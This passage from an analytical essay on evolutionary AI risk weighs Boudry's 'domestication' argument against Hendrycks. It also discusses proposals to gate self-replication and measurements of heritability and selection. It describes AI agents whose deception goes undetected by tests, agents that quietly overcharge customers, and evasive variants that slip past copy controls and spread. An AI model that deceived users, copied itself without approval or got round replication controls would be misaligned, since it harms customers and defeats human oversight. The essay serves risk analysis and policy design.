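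Real buyers can protect themselves better than the simulated ones because they can check work, share their experiences and sue. Boudry also points out that AI companies retrain models that appear deceptive, and companies can run far more tests than a customer can. Still, retraining removes only the deception that the tests reveal. If deception is harder to detect in some versions than in others, those versions are more likely to pass the tests.

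Selection on visible behaviour can also improve hidden behaviour if the two are correlated. If agents that are honest when customers can check are usually honest the rest of the time, choosing them will increase both kinds of honesty. Domestication is therefore a good reply to Hendrycks for traits that people can see and traits correlated with them, but it gives little reassurance about other traits.

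### Controlling replication

The two sides agree more about policy than about how close the danger is. *Evolvable AI* proposes to "gate replication", so that AI systems cannot copy themselves freely, and to treat modified versions of a model as genetic material. It also proposes making deception less rewarding. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

A control on copying can shrink a population without stopping every copy. If each agent would otherwise leave three copies before it stopped running, blocking more than two-thirds of those copies would bring the average below one. But the control also selects for agents that can get around it. Boudry quotes a passage in which Müller and colleagues compare this to the way antibiotics promote resistance.

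Suppose the control blocks 80% of the copies that ordinary agents attempt, so that each makes 0.6 successful copies on average. It blocks only 50% of those attempted by a rare evasive type, so that each of these makes 1.5. After ten generations, 100 ordinary agents would dwindle to about one or none, while a single evasive agent would have about 58 descendants on average. The average rate of copying would look safely low at first. Tests of such a control should therefore measure how well it stops the most evasive agents, not only the average one.

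Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This is a reasonable argument against assuming that escaped agents would destroy humanity, but such agents could still do a great deal of lasting damage, as antibiotic-resistant bacteria do.

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes more specific limits. Agents should not be able to obtain cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves without supervision, and each version should carry a revocable signature. Conway Cloud is an attempt to let agents obtain computing on their own, which the first limit would prohibit. A limit on computing purchases would be useful even if an agent had already obtained its own code, because a copy needs somewhere to run before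 it can reproduce.

Controlling replication does not help when people approve the copying. If a company makes a million copies of an agent that quietly overcharges its customers, the company has authorized every copy. Preventing this harm requires better checks on the agent's work, or penalties large enough to make cheating unprofitable.

### Measurements that would decide the matter

Rana and Singh suggest checking whether an AI system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in them, whether that material changes, whether some variants do better than others, and whether the system has access to outside tools and services. Such a check could show that evolution is possible, but predicting whether harmful behaviour will spread takes further measurements.

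The heritability of harmful behaviour is the share of a difference between parent versions that persists in their offspring. Suppose agents in one line deceive customers in 20% of jobs and agents in another do so in 10%. If their offspring do so in 16% and 12%, the difference has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 4, so the heritability is 0.4. If the agents that reproduce then deceive 5 points more often than the average agent, and nothing else changes, deception will rise by about 2 points in the next generation.

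This comparison needs records of which version came from which, which Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep. Researchers would also have to test all the offspring under the same conditions, or they might mistake the effects of a shared market or a shared language model for inheritance. Spore.fun's agents shared both a market and a language model, so a resemblance between a parent and its offspring would be weak evidence of inheritance.

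The number of copies that agents make without human approval would help settle the dispute between Boudry and his critics. Laboratory demonstrations show that copying is possible, but not whether copies in the outside world can find computing time, avoid removal and make further copies. If the average agent leaves far fewer than one lasting copy, and no evasive type does much better, AI is still domesticated in Boudry's sense. If any type regularly leaves more than one, the ecosystem scenario has begun, even if the agents are not very intelligent.

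Hendrycks's second premise depends on the link between harm and income. Researchers could compare the earnings of agents that cheat with those of agents that do not, after subtracting fines, refunds and lost business. But more capable agents might both cheat more and earn more, even if cheating does not raise their income. A better test would randomly assign stricter or looser rules to otherwise identical agents and compare their net incomes. To avoid harming real customers, researchers could run it in a market with paid volunteers who know that some sellers may mislead them.

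They would also have to follow the agents' offspring, since an agent's income may not match how much it is copied. In May 2025, the original Spore.fun agent still had about $114,000 in its wallet but no living descendants.
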